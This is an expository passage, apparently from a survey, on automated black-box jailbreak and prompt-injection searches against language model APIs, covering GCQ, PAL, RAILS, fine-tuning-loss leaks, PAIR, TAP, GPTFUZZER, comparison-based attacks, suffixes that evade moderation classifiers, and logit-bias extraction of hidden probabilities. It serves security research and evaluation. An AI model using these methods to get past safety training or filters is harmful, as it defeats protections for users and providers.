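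In the attack, the suffix followed a long handwritten prompt that the researchers had adapted to the model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this prompt succeeded on all 50 requests without any search. For GPT-4o, the researchers also started the search from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. The 100% success rate is therefore much better evidence of how weak the models' safeguards were against the combined attack than of how much the logprobs contributed.

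### Dividing the work between surrogate and target

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then tests the shortlisted swaps by computing their exact loss. The second step requires only loss values, so an attacker can run it against a remote model whose API returns scores. Hayase and colleagues did this in their greedy coordinate query (GCQ) attack, using a surrogate model to produce the shortlist.

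GCQ keeps a list of the best adversarial strings found so far. In each round it takes the best string, makes thousands of variants that differ from it by one token and computes their losses on the surrogate. It then sends the variants with the lowest losses to the target, and those that do well enough there replace the worst strings on the list. In the experiments on GPT-3.5, GCQ used the surrogate to cut 8,192 variants per round to 32.

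A poor surrogate can still help choose variants. If one variant in 100 lowers the target's loss, 32 random variants contain an average of 0.32 that do. If one in ten of the variants the surrogate ranks highest lowers the loss, 32 of those contain an average of 3.2. Hayase and colleagues used Mistral 7B as their surrogate, a model without safety training that would have been unsuitable for pure transfer.

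The test with exact harmful strings gives the clearest evidence that the target's scores matter. Pure transfer had failed completely on this test, but GCQ produced 38.8% of the 574 strings with Vicuna 13B as surrogate and Vicuna 7B as target. However, the open-model experiments used nearly 400 times as many queries as Hayase and colleagues allowed themselves on GPT-3.5.

Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text rather than holding a conversation, GCQ got the model to output 79.6% of the target strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. All 574 attempts cost $80 in total. The search depended on starting from a prompt that already repeated the target string, and 28% of the strings needed no search because the model continued the repetition. With random starting prompts, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings. Long strings were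 harder until the researchers lengthened the prompt to match.

Getting a model to write a string the attacker already has reveals no dangerous knowledge. The attack matters more when the output triggers an action, such as a command to a connected tool.

The endpoint's scores were slightly noisy. When Hayase and colleagues measured one prompt 1,000 times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst strings on GCQ's list usually differed in loss by at least 3, so a single measurement was enough to rank them. About 90% of the successful prompts worked on a second try.

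Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) developed much the same design at the same time in *PAL*. Scoring candidates took many calls because OpenAI's chat endpoint returned logprobs for only five tokens per position, and recovering a missing one took two calls. With a desired opening of 18 tokens and 32 candidates per step, each step would take 2 × 18 × 32 = 1,152 calls, so a budget of 25,000 calls would allow only 21 steps. PAL therefore dropped a candidate as soon as the target wrote a wrong token, since the later tokens no longer mattered. Hayase and colleagues stopped early in a similar way, which cut their costs by about 30%.

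PAL succeeded on 48% of requests with Llama-2-7B. A version that replaced the surrogate with random search reached 26% within 25,000 queries, so the surrogate seems to have helped considerably at this budget. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the reported success rate is 84% in the abstract but 74% in the introduction, which specifies the 1106 version. The average cost of a successful jailbreak was $0.88.

### Scores from safety classifiers

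Hayase and colleagues also tested a variant without the surrogate. It first tries one random swap at each position, then tries more swaps only where the loss fell most. On Vicuna 7B, it was about 30% more efficient than the original GCG, although it used no gradients.

They ran this variant on OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores a text between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content and flags each score above a threshold. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, but the attack didn't need them because it looked for a suffix that lowered the sum of the scores.

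The hardest version of the task was to find one suffix for many texts. Hayase and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix on 20 harmful strings and appended it to the other 554. The endpoint flagged no category for 99.2% of them. About 34% of the full set had passed without a suffix, so if the 554 were typical, the suffix worked on roughly 99% of the texts that would otherwise have been flagged. The search took 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, or 64,000 scored texts. With a five-token suffix, the unflagged share was 94.8% after 40,000 requests.

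Llama Guard 7B, an open classifier from Meta, was somewhat harder to fool than OpenAI's classifier. Adding 20-token suffixes, optimised separately for each text, got 87% of texts past it after 320 queries per text, compared with 91% for OpenAI's.

These tests provide little evidence about filters that return only a refusal, which is how providers usually run the classifiers around their chat models. The tests also left out the main model, which would still have to answer the request.

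### A compliant opening and a harmful answer

GCG, PAL and GCQ all try to make a specific text more likely. This objective matches the attacker's goal when the goal is an exact string. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker wants a useful answer, and raises the probability of a compliant opening only because that is easier to measure than usefulness. Nurlanov and colleagues call this difference the "objective gap" and designed their method, RAILS (random iterative local search), to address it.

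Part of the gap comes from the loss itself. Suppose the desired opening has two tokens. With suffix 1 the model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9, and with suffix 2 it gives them 0.55 and 0.6. The losses are 0.90 and 1.11, so suffix 1 looks better. But if another first token has a probability of 0.5 with suffix 1, a model that always picks its most likely token will never write the desired opening. With suffix 2 it will write both tokens. RAILS adds a stricter loss, which replaces the usual value for a token with a large constant $C$ if the model has already departed from the opening:

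$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if any token before } k \text{ is wrong} \\ -\log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $C = 100$, the totals are 100.8 for suffix 1 and 1.11 for suffix 2, and the order is now right.

The rest of the gap comes from what the model writes after the opening. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 begins its reply with "Sure" and refuses in the same sentence. A loss computed only on the opening cannot detect this. RAILS therefore saves every suffix it tests and picks 100 at the end, half with the lowest losses of the whole search and half that were the best in randomly chosen rounds. The researchers generated a full reply with each of the 100, used a classifier to find those that worked, and included up to 20 of these in the final attack.

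On Llama 2, the basic random search succeeded 42% of the time and the full method 80%. Leaving out the stricter loss lowered the full method's rate to 77%, and allowing only one final attempt lowered it to 78%, so most of the gain comes from choosing among saved suffixes. Choosing varied suffixes also worked better than choosing by loss alone, because the 100 suffixes with the lowest loss tended to be near-copies of one suffix.

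The 78% ASR@1 took more than one call to the target. Llama 2 both supplied the scores and was the model under attack, so an outsider would have needed about 250,000 evaluations and 100 trial replies from it before the final attempt. GCG reached 45% in the same comparison without trial replies. The experiment is good evidence that low loss is an unreliable sign of a working jailbreak, but it doesn't show that random search is a better optimiser than GCG.

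In its best configuration, RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of requests with Llama 2, 92.7% with Llama 3 and 100% with three other open models. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search with a handwritten prompt did slightly better on Llama 3, at 95.0%, though Nurlanov and colleagues took the rates for rival methods from earlier papers. The first success took an average of 12 rounds on Vicuna and 173 on Llama 2, or about 12,000 and 177,000 evaluations at 1,024 candidates per round.

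Nurlanov and colleagues ran all of these searches on open models and attacked closed models only by transfer. They didn't test the attack against classifiers that a provider might add, but they did simulate a filter that rejects text with low probability under a language model, which random-looking suffixes usually have. When the filter was strict enough to block 5% of real users' prompts, RAILS still succeeded 38% of the time on Llama 2, and GCG succeeded 14% of the time.

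### The loss that a fine-tuning service returned

A provider that hides logprobs on its main endpoint can still reveal similar numbers through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The service reports a training loss so customers can see whether training is working. This loss is essentially the one that a jailbreak or prompt injection search tries to lower.

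Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini to obtain losses for candidate attacks. They submitted the attacks as training inputs and could choose both the input and the output. They kept the training so weak that it hardly changed the model, so the reported losses were close to those of the original Gemini model.

To find out how much the numbers revealed, they compared them with average logprobs from Vertex AI. The relationship seemed to be

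$$\text{reported loss} = K(X) + \text{loss of the output given } X$$

where $K(X)$ is an unknown amount that depends on the input $X$. This term gets in the way because the attacker is comparing different inputs. If two candidates have true losses of 5 and 4 but extra terms of 1 and 3, the service reports 6 and 7, and the worse candidate looks better. The extra term matters less as the output gets longer, and for long outputs the correlation with the logprobs was almost perfect. For short ones the signal was noisy but still useful. Among ten variants of a question, the one with the lowest reported loss was usually one of the best few by true logprob.

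The attack then used random token swaps to strengthen 40 existing prompt injections. As a control, Labunets and colleagues ran the same procedure with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search with reported losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Slightly more than half of the improvement came from the losses. The control also did well because both searches sampled replies in every round and kept the injection that worked best, so even random changes had many chances to succeed. When the researchers tried the injections on Gemini 2.0 Flash, those from the guided search succeeded 86.5% to 90.5% of the time and those from the control 82.5% to 90%, so the losses added little there.

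Fine-tuning was free at the time, and the replies for all the attacks cost less than $10 in total. But each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Optimised injections had looked much weaker in Google's own tests of Gemini 1.5 Flash. By Labunets and colleagues' account, Google used 15 million queries and internal access to search for universal injections, which succeeded at most 9% of the time. The two results don't conflict, because improving each injection separately is easier than finding a universal one.

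Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer run fine-tuning that barely changed the model, and required each reported loss to cover at least four examples. The researchers had shown the attack only on Gemini, but they thought the same idea could apply to other fine-tuning services. They also warned that such restrictions hurt honest customers, who sometimes need fine control over training and always need some measure of progress.

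### Endpoints that still return scores

All these attacks need a numerical measure of the attacker's progress, and many endpoints, including those for OpenAI's most capable models, no longer return one. GCQ's method for recovering missing logprobs stopped working on OpenAI's models in March 2024, when the company changed the setting the method relied on, though a much more expensive method remained for a time. Claude models did not return logprobs in 2024, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run their search on them and used transfer or prefill attacks instead.

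*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how common scores are. The researchers sent a short prompt to every endpoint listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs when asked, with a maximum of 5, 8 or 20 per position depending on the provider. The 23% is a share of endpoints, not of users or models. Where an endpoint hosts an open model, an attacker could also download the weights and get better scores by running the model locally.

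A model family can also return logprobs through one API but not another. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Google's Gemini API returned no token logprobs, but Vertex AI did. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek's endpoint as returning up to 20 alternatives per token, with a warning that some endpoints for reasoning models may restrict this. Hayase and colleagues left attacks on endpoints without usable logprobs to future work.

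## Searching when only text comes back

Attacks on endpoints that return only text repeat four steps: propose a prompt, send it to the target model, have a judge assess the reply, and use the result to revise the prompt. They differ mainly in what writes the prompts and how much it learns from a failure.

### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model writes the prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, instructed this attacker model to find ordinary-language wording that would get the target to fulfil a harmful request. After each failure, the attacker model receives its earlier prompts, the replies and the judge's verdicts, writes a short assessment of what to improve and tries again. The target receives only the latest prompt.

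PAIR ran 30 of these conversations per request, with up to three attempts in each, so its success rates are ASR@90. Of 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 88 against Vicuna, 73 against Gemini Pro, 51 against GPT-3.5, 48 against GPT-4, 4 against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.1. A successful attack took an average of 10 target calls on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4, while GCG used about 256,000 evaluations per request on the open models. PAIR's averages exclude failed attacks. If every failure on GPT-4 used all 90 calls, PAIR used about 121 calls per success.

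Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation. Later attempts helped less and less, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts the attacker model got stuck in a loop. In a separate test on Vicuna, leaving out the written assessments lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%, and leaving out the example jailbreaks in the attacker's instructions instead lowered it to 76%. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from many fresh starts by a well-instructed model than from learning from refusals.

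*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which develops several prompts side by side. In each round, the attacker model writes four new versions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model (GPT-4) discards any version that is no longer a request for the same information, such as a question about repairing a stop sign when the original request was about cutting one down. This check uses no target calls. The target then answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator rates the replies from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply is rated 10; otherwise, the ten highest-rated prompts go on to the next round.

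The table shows results on 50 requests, with the average number of target calls in brackets. These averages include failures. For the last two columns, the researchers themselves graded the replies without knowing which method had produced them.

| Target | PAIR, graded by GPT-4 | TAP, graded by GPT-4 | PAIR, graded by people | TAP, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) | 0% | 4% |
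| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) | 58% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) | 62% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) | 22% | 42% |

TAP did better than PAIR with both GPT-4 and people grading the replies, but the size of its lead depended on the grader. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP led by 40 points when GPT-4 graded and by 18 when people did. On GPT-4o, its lead was larger when people graded. GPT-4 also guided both searches, so its grades are not an independent check. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used twice as many calls as PAIR, so that comparison is also uneven.

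Both of TAP's additions helped. On GPT-4 Turbo, writing only one version per prompt lowered success from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated this search up to 40 times per request. Keeping the off-topic prompts lowered success to 72% and raised the average number of calls from 22.5 to 55.4. With Llama Guard filtering GPT-4o's output, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests, but it needed 50 calls on average instead of 16.

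### Mutation and selection

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts, combine parts of the better ones, make random changes and let the best of the results replace the worst. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, evolved suffixes of random tokens in this way, looking for a universal jailbreak. They had no access to the target's loss, so they used a separate model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. A suffix's score, or fitness, was the cosine similarity between the vector $u$ of the target's reply and the vector $v$ of a reply the attacker would like:

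$$\text{fitness} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If the reply's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the desired one is (1, 0), the fitness is 0.6. A reply at (0.8, 0.6) scores higher, at 0.8, but it could still be a refusal that just contains more detail about the topic.

In *Open Sesame*, Lapid and colleagues ran 100 generations of 10, 20 or 30 suffixes and tested each suffix on 50 requests, which took 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 queries. They used local copies of Llama 2 and Vicuna, where queries carry no API fees. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), a paper on a genetic algorithm for suffixes, notes that Open Sesame's nonsensical tokens make its prompts easier to detect, and describes GeneShift, which evolves readable scenarios instead.

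Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program is given many altered inputs until one makes it fail. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a gap for the harmful question. It picks a template and has ChatGPT rephrase it, shorten it, extend it, merge it with another or write a new one in the same style. It then tries the result on the target, adding it to the pool if it succeeds and discarding it otherwise.

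The best handwritten template worked on 99 of 100 questions with ChatGPT, which left the search almost nothing to improve. Llama 2 was a more useful test because the 77 templates together worked on only 54 questions. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries for each of the other 46. They report success rates above 90% on Llama 2 even when the search starts from templates that had failed.

They also report that templates from the search transferred to Claude 2 with a 90% success rate, whereas PAIR never succeeded on Claude 2.1. One method's failure is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe. The results don't show that fuzzing is better than PAIR, because the two tests used different questions and judges, and perhaps different versions of the model.

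### Refusals that all look alike

Suppose a change to a prompt raises the probability of a particular harmful reply from 0.01% to 1%. An attacker who could compute the loss on that reply would see it fall from 9.2 to 4.6 and keep the change. When only text comes back, the attacker still gets a refusal 99 times out of 100, worded much like the last one. The judge gives both prompts the lowest score, so the attacker cannot tell that the new prompt is a hundred times more likely to produce the harmful reply.

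Until a proposal succeeds, such a search is guesswork. If each proposal has an independent chance $p$ of success, the first success takes $1/p$ target calls on average, which is 20 calls when $p$ is 5% and a million when $p$ is one in a million. The source of the proposals therefore matters a great deal. PAIR and TAP use a language model that can already phrase jailbreaks the way people do, and GPTFUZZER starts with templates that have worked before.

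Replies that differ from one another give the search more information. Yu and colleagues distinguish full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. In a partial refusal, the model may adopt the role the prompt describes but withhold the harmful content, so the attacker learns that part of the prompt worked.

An attacker can also get a graded signal from a surrogate model. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, trained a simple classifier on a surrogate's internal activity to estimate how likely a prompt is to be refused. Their method, TriageFuzz, uses this estimate to find which parts of a prompt contribute most to refusal and to choose which candidates to develop. They report success rates of 84% on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5 within 25 queries.

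This works only if models tend to refuse the same prompts. Chen and colleagues scored a set of prompts with several models and found that the models ranked them similarly, with correlations often near 0.9. But the set mixed harmful and harmless prompts. If half were harmful, two models whose rankings matched only in separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones would still have a rank correlation of 0.75. The attack depends on ranking different wordings of one harmful request, which is harder, so the correlation supports it less than it appears to.

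### What a judge's score measures

The loss on the attacker's target text changes slightly with almost every token swap, even if the model never writes that text. A judge scores the model's reply, so the score changes only when the reply does. But a judge can give a useful answer a high score however it is worded.

Scoring prompts on a ten-point scale instead of yes or no did not measurably help TAP. When Mehrotra and colleagues had the evaluator return only yes or no, success on GPT-4 Turbo was 86%, compared with 84% on the ten-point scale, a difference of one request. Any success stops the search, so with yes-or-no scores all prompts that reach the end of a round are tied, and TAP keeps ten arbitrarily instead of choosing the ten best. Even without the ratings, the attacker model could still read the replies.

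Errors by the judge matter much more. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate fell to 4%. It declared success too early, and the search stopped after 4.4 calls on average. Even a small rate of false alarms adds up over a search. If a judge wrongly accepts 7% of failed replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 calls is

$$1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 77\%$$

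Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as PAIR's judge for this kind of reason. On 100 replies graded by three experts, it had a false alarm rate of 7%, compared with 16% for GPT-4. But it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, whereas GPT-4 missed 7%, so PAIR's success rates may be too low. (PAIR and TAP also had the targets write only 150 tokens per reply, which makes judging harder.)

Yu and colleagues trained a judge on replies they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels 96% of the time. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught only 13% of the jailbroken replies. One likely reason is that a reply with no toxic words can still be harmful because of the question it answers.

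### Asking the target to compare two inputs

The attack in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a random local search that uses the target model's own comparisons instead of a score. After each change to the prompt, it asks the target which of the two versions is more likely to produce the result the attacker wants, and keeps the one the target picks. The target may answer this question even when it would refuse both prompts, so the search can make progress before any prompt has succeeded.

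An attacker could instead ask the target to rate each input on a numerical scale, but the ratings can be too coarse to show small changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model whose logits they could read. They altered a picture of a dog in steps, using the true logits to lower the model's confidence that it showed a dog. At each step they also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. The answers were almost all 0, 5 or 95. If the model's real confidence drops from 97% to 93%, the rating may well be 95 both times, and the attacker can't see the drop.

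They then showed the model pairs of pictures and found that, on average, its choices followed the difference in logits. The model wrongly preferred the new picture only when the two were nearly equal, which does little harm to the search. It more often rejected a better picture, which slows the search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction. This check covers one model and one kind of task. Outsiders could try a similar check on closed models that returned logprobs, such as GPT-4o mini, but not on those that returned none, such as the Claude models.

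For pictures, the attack had a budget of 1,000 queries and counted as successful if the model no longer recognised the object. The table gives success rates on 57 pictures. The transferred pictures came from three open image models. Where logprobs were available, Zhang and colleagues also ran the search using them instead of the comparisons.

| Target | Comparisons | Logprobs | Transfer | Transfer, then comparisons |
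|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available | 35.1% | 59.6% |
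| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

On most targets, transfer alone worked better than comparisons alone. Adding comparisons to transfer helped most where transfer was weak. On Claude Opus 4, for example, it raised the success rate by 33 points. It added only 2 points on GPT-4o mini, where transfer had already succeeded on nearly every picture.

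The attack did better on text. Across all the experiments, its average query count ranged from 5 to 450. In jailbreak tests on 50 requests with a budget of 200 queries, it raised success from 0% to 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 (12.5 queries on average), from 28% to 98% on GPT-4.1 mini (4.9) and from 0% to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4 (79.3). These searches started from handwritten prompts by Andriushchenko and colleagues. When the search on Sonnet 3.5 started from a random suffix instead, success fell to 78% and the average rose to 27.9 queries. For prompt injection on GPT-4o, searching with comparisons raised success from 23.2% to 75.0%, close to the 76.8% reached with logprobs.

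An attack that succeeds after five queries has had few comparisons to guide its search, so some of the gain may come simply from trying several suffixes. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with the starting prompt and with a search that used logprobs, but neither comparison isolates this effect. Labunets and colleagues used random numbers to isolate it in their fine-tuning attack.

### Are more capable models more exposed?

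Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare inputs more accurately. The Qwen results support this, as the success rate rose from 5.3% to 21.0% and 47.4% with model size. The smallest model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the two. When the attack used logprobs instead of comparisons, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to attack, so its greater vulnerability to the comparison attack can't come from being easier to fool in general.

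Support is weak outside the Qwen family. The two Llama models differ by one picture out of 57. GPT-5 mini was less exposed than the older GPT-4o mini (35.1% versus 50.8%), and Claude Opus 4 was less exposed than Claude Haiku 3.5. In the jailbreak tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4. In the prompt injection tests, GPT-4o was harder to attack than GPT-4o mini, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 was slightly easier to attack than Claude Haiku 3.5.

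The evidence fits the narrower claim that a model needs some minimum ability before its comparisons help an attacker, but that above this minimum other differences, such as safety training, can matter more than ability. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, so the attacker got no signal from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such comparisons more generally, but warn that this could also block legitimate uses.

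### How many samples it takes to choose

A model that samples its replies may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. An attacker choosing between two prompts can therefore only estimate their success rates, by counting successes over repeated tries. Suppose prompt A succeeds 10% of the time and prompt B 15%. If the attacker tries each once, the two results match 78% of the time, usually because both are refusals.

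To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at a significance level of 5% (two-sided) and with 80% power, each prompt needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

replies. The 5% is the chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 80% is the chance of finding one that exists. For 10% and 15%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2175}{0.0025} \approx 680$$

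Comparing these two prompts properly therefore takes about 1,360 target calls, many times more than PAIR or TAP uses for a whole request. With logprobs, Hayase and colleagues needed only one measurement per string.

The number of replies needed grows with the square of the precision required. Telling a 10% rate from a 12.5% rate takes about 2,500 replies per prompt, while telling 10% from 50% takes 17. Small improvements therefore take too many replies to detect, which is a good reason for text-only methods to rewrite whole prompts instead of swapping single tokens.

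A search can use weaker evidence than a scientific test because a wrong choice only slows it down. With 20 replies each, the better prompt, B, has more successes than A 59% of the time and fewer 23% of the time, and they tie otherwise. That is enough for the search to improve on average over many such choices. But a prompt that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence), so a search that drops every prompt after one refusal will discard many good ones.

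Another problem is that choosing the best of many candidates favors lucky ones. Suppose 50 prompts all have a true success rate of 10% and the attacker tests each one 20 times. There is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed five times or more, which looks like a rate of 25% or better. If that prompt is tested again, its measured rate will fall back to about 10%. Without a second test, an attacker will build on a prompt that was merely lucky, and a researcher will overstate the attack's success rate.

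The formula that GPTFUZZER can use to choose templates is one way to spread a limited number of trials. It comes from research on bandit problems, where a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each template gets the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n + 1}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average success so far, $n$ the number of times the program has picked it, $N$ the total number of rounds and $c$ a constant. With $N = 50$ and $c = 0.5$, a template that has averaged 0.3 over 20 trials scores 0.61, while one that has averaged 0.2 over 2 trials scores 1.01 and goes next. Yu and colleagues found that this rule can still concentrate on the descendants of one early success, so they added a penalty for long lines of descent and a chance of returning to older templates.

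In a search for a universal jailbreak, the choice of test requests also adds noise. Lapid and colleagues drew a separate random set of 50 requests for each suffix, so a suffix could score higher because its requests were easier. If they had counted successes instead of measuring similarity, the measured difference between two suffixes with true success rates of 10% and 15% would have had a standard error of 6.6 points, which is larger than the true difference of 5 points. Testing both suffixes on the same requests would remove some of this noise without requiring more queries.

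Chao and colleagues avoided sampling noise by setting the target models' temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most likely token. Mehrotra and colleagues did the same where the endpoint allowed it. Each prompt then needs only one call, but the result is a poor guide to how often the prompt would work at the temperature an ordinary chatbot uses. A prompt that succeeds 40% of the time at that temperature may always fail at zero.

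Zhang and colleagues also get noisy comparisons, and they suggest asking the target several times and taking the majority answer. If the target picks the better input 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right 84% of the time, but each step then takes five calls. The gain disappears if the target makes the same mistake every time, as the smallest Qwen model did.

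## Truncated probabilities, shortened replies and hidden reasoning

An endpoint rarely returns everything the target model computed. It may list only a few probabilities, cut off or replace the reply, and withhold the reasoning that came before it. This gives an attacker less information to guide the search. Shortened replies also make it harder for attackers and researchers to tell whether an attack worked.

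### Probabilities outside the top k

Endpoints with score access usually return logprobs for only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. As of 4 October 2026, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* listed a maximum of 20. If the token the model wrote is not among the top 20, the endpoint returns −9999 instead of the token's logprob.

A top-$k$ list hides all but $k$ tokens but doesn't stop the model from writing the others. Top-$k$ sampling, which *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes as a way of choosing the next token, sets the probability of the other tokens to zero, so the model can't write them.

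The list still puts an upper limit on each hidden token. A hidden token can't be more likely than the last token on the list, and it can't have more probability than the listed tokens leave over:

$$p_i \le \min\Big(p_{(k)},\ 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)}\Big)$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. A sample response on OpenAI's page lists two candidates for the first word, "Hello" with a logprob of −0.317 and "Hi" with −1.319. These are probabilities of 72.8% and 26.7%, which leave 0.45% for the rest of the vocabulary, so no other token can have a logprob above −5.4. (The page labels the sample as GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off, but its timestamp is from December 2023, so the numbers must come from an older model.)

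An upper limit doesn't help an attacker compare two hidden probabilities. Suppose the last token on the list has a probability of 0.5% and the attacker's target token has 0.01%. A change to the prompt that raises the target to 0.4% makes it 40 times as likely, but it stays off the list. If another change raises it to 0.6%, it appears, and the attacker can then measure small improvements. Until then the attacker can't tell which changes help, which is one reason to start from a prompt that already works fairly well. A longer list also helps, because a token missing from a list of $k$ has a probability of at most $1/(k+1)$, which is 16.7% for a list of five and 4.8% for a list of 20.

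An API can also return fewer alternative tokens than its documentation suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a logprob for the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, so the error was probably a bug and not a policy.

Rounding can hide small improvements even for tokens on the list. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16 for their logits, a compact number format with only two or three significant digits. A BF16 logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. The researchers identified the format from the logprobs returned by a single call. Converting logits to logprobs shifts them all by the same constant, so they looked for a shift that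 turned every returned value back into a number the format can represent.

### How logit bias revealed hidden logprobs

Until March 2024, callers could recover hidden logprobs from OpenAI's endpoints with logit bias, a setting that adds a number to a token's logit before the softmax. Developers use it to ban or favour particular words. Suppose the most likely token $R$ has logit $z_R$ and a hidden token $i$ has logit $z_i$. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it onto the list next to $R$. The softmax subtracts the same constant from both logits, so the constant cancels when the caller subtracts one returned logprob, $y'_R$, from the other, $y'_i$:

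$$z_i - z_R = y'_i - y'_R - B$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and an endpoint returns logprobs for only the top two. Adding a bias of 5 to the third token's logit brings it into the top two, with a logprob of −0.07 against −3.07 for the first token. The third token's logprob is then 3 higher than the first's, so without the bias it would be 2 lower. The first token's logprob without the bias is −0.41, so the third's is −2.41.

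PAL and GCQ needed such values for only a few tokens at a time. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently used the same trick to recover the logprobs of the whole vocabulary, and from those worked out facts about the model itself. With a list of five, $R$ takes one place and each call reveals four other tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 calls for a single prompt. OpenAI's endpoint also returned slightly different values from call to call. Assuming four versions of each output, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the job would take 133,000 calls.

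A model computes all its logits as a fixed linear function of a much shorter internal vector with $d$ entries. An attacker can find $d$ by collecting the full logits for more and more prompts, because after $d$ prompts each new set of logits is a linear combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues found $d$ for five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed all five values. For two older models, ada and babbage, they also recovered the final layer of weights, up to a linear transformation, for less than $20.

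Finlayson and colleagues estimated $d$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4,096. Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, which they thought was too high because of faulty outputs. They also pointed out that after the first $d$ sets of logits are collected, each later set takes fewer API calls, because the values for $d$ tokens determine all the others. They estimated that this reduces the calls per prompt from 25,000 to about 800. One person could publish the first sets for everyone to use.

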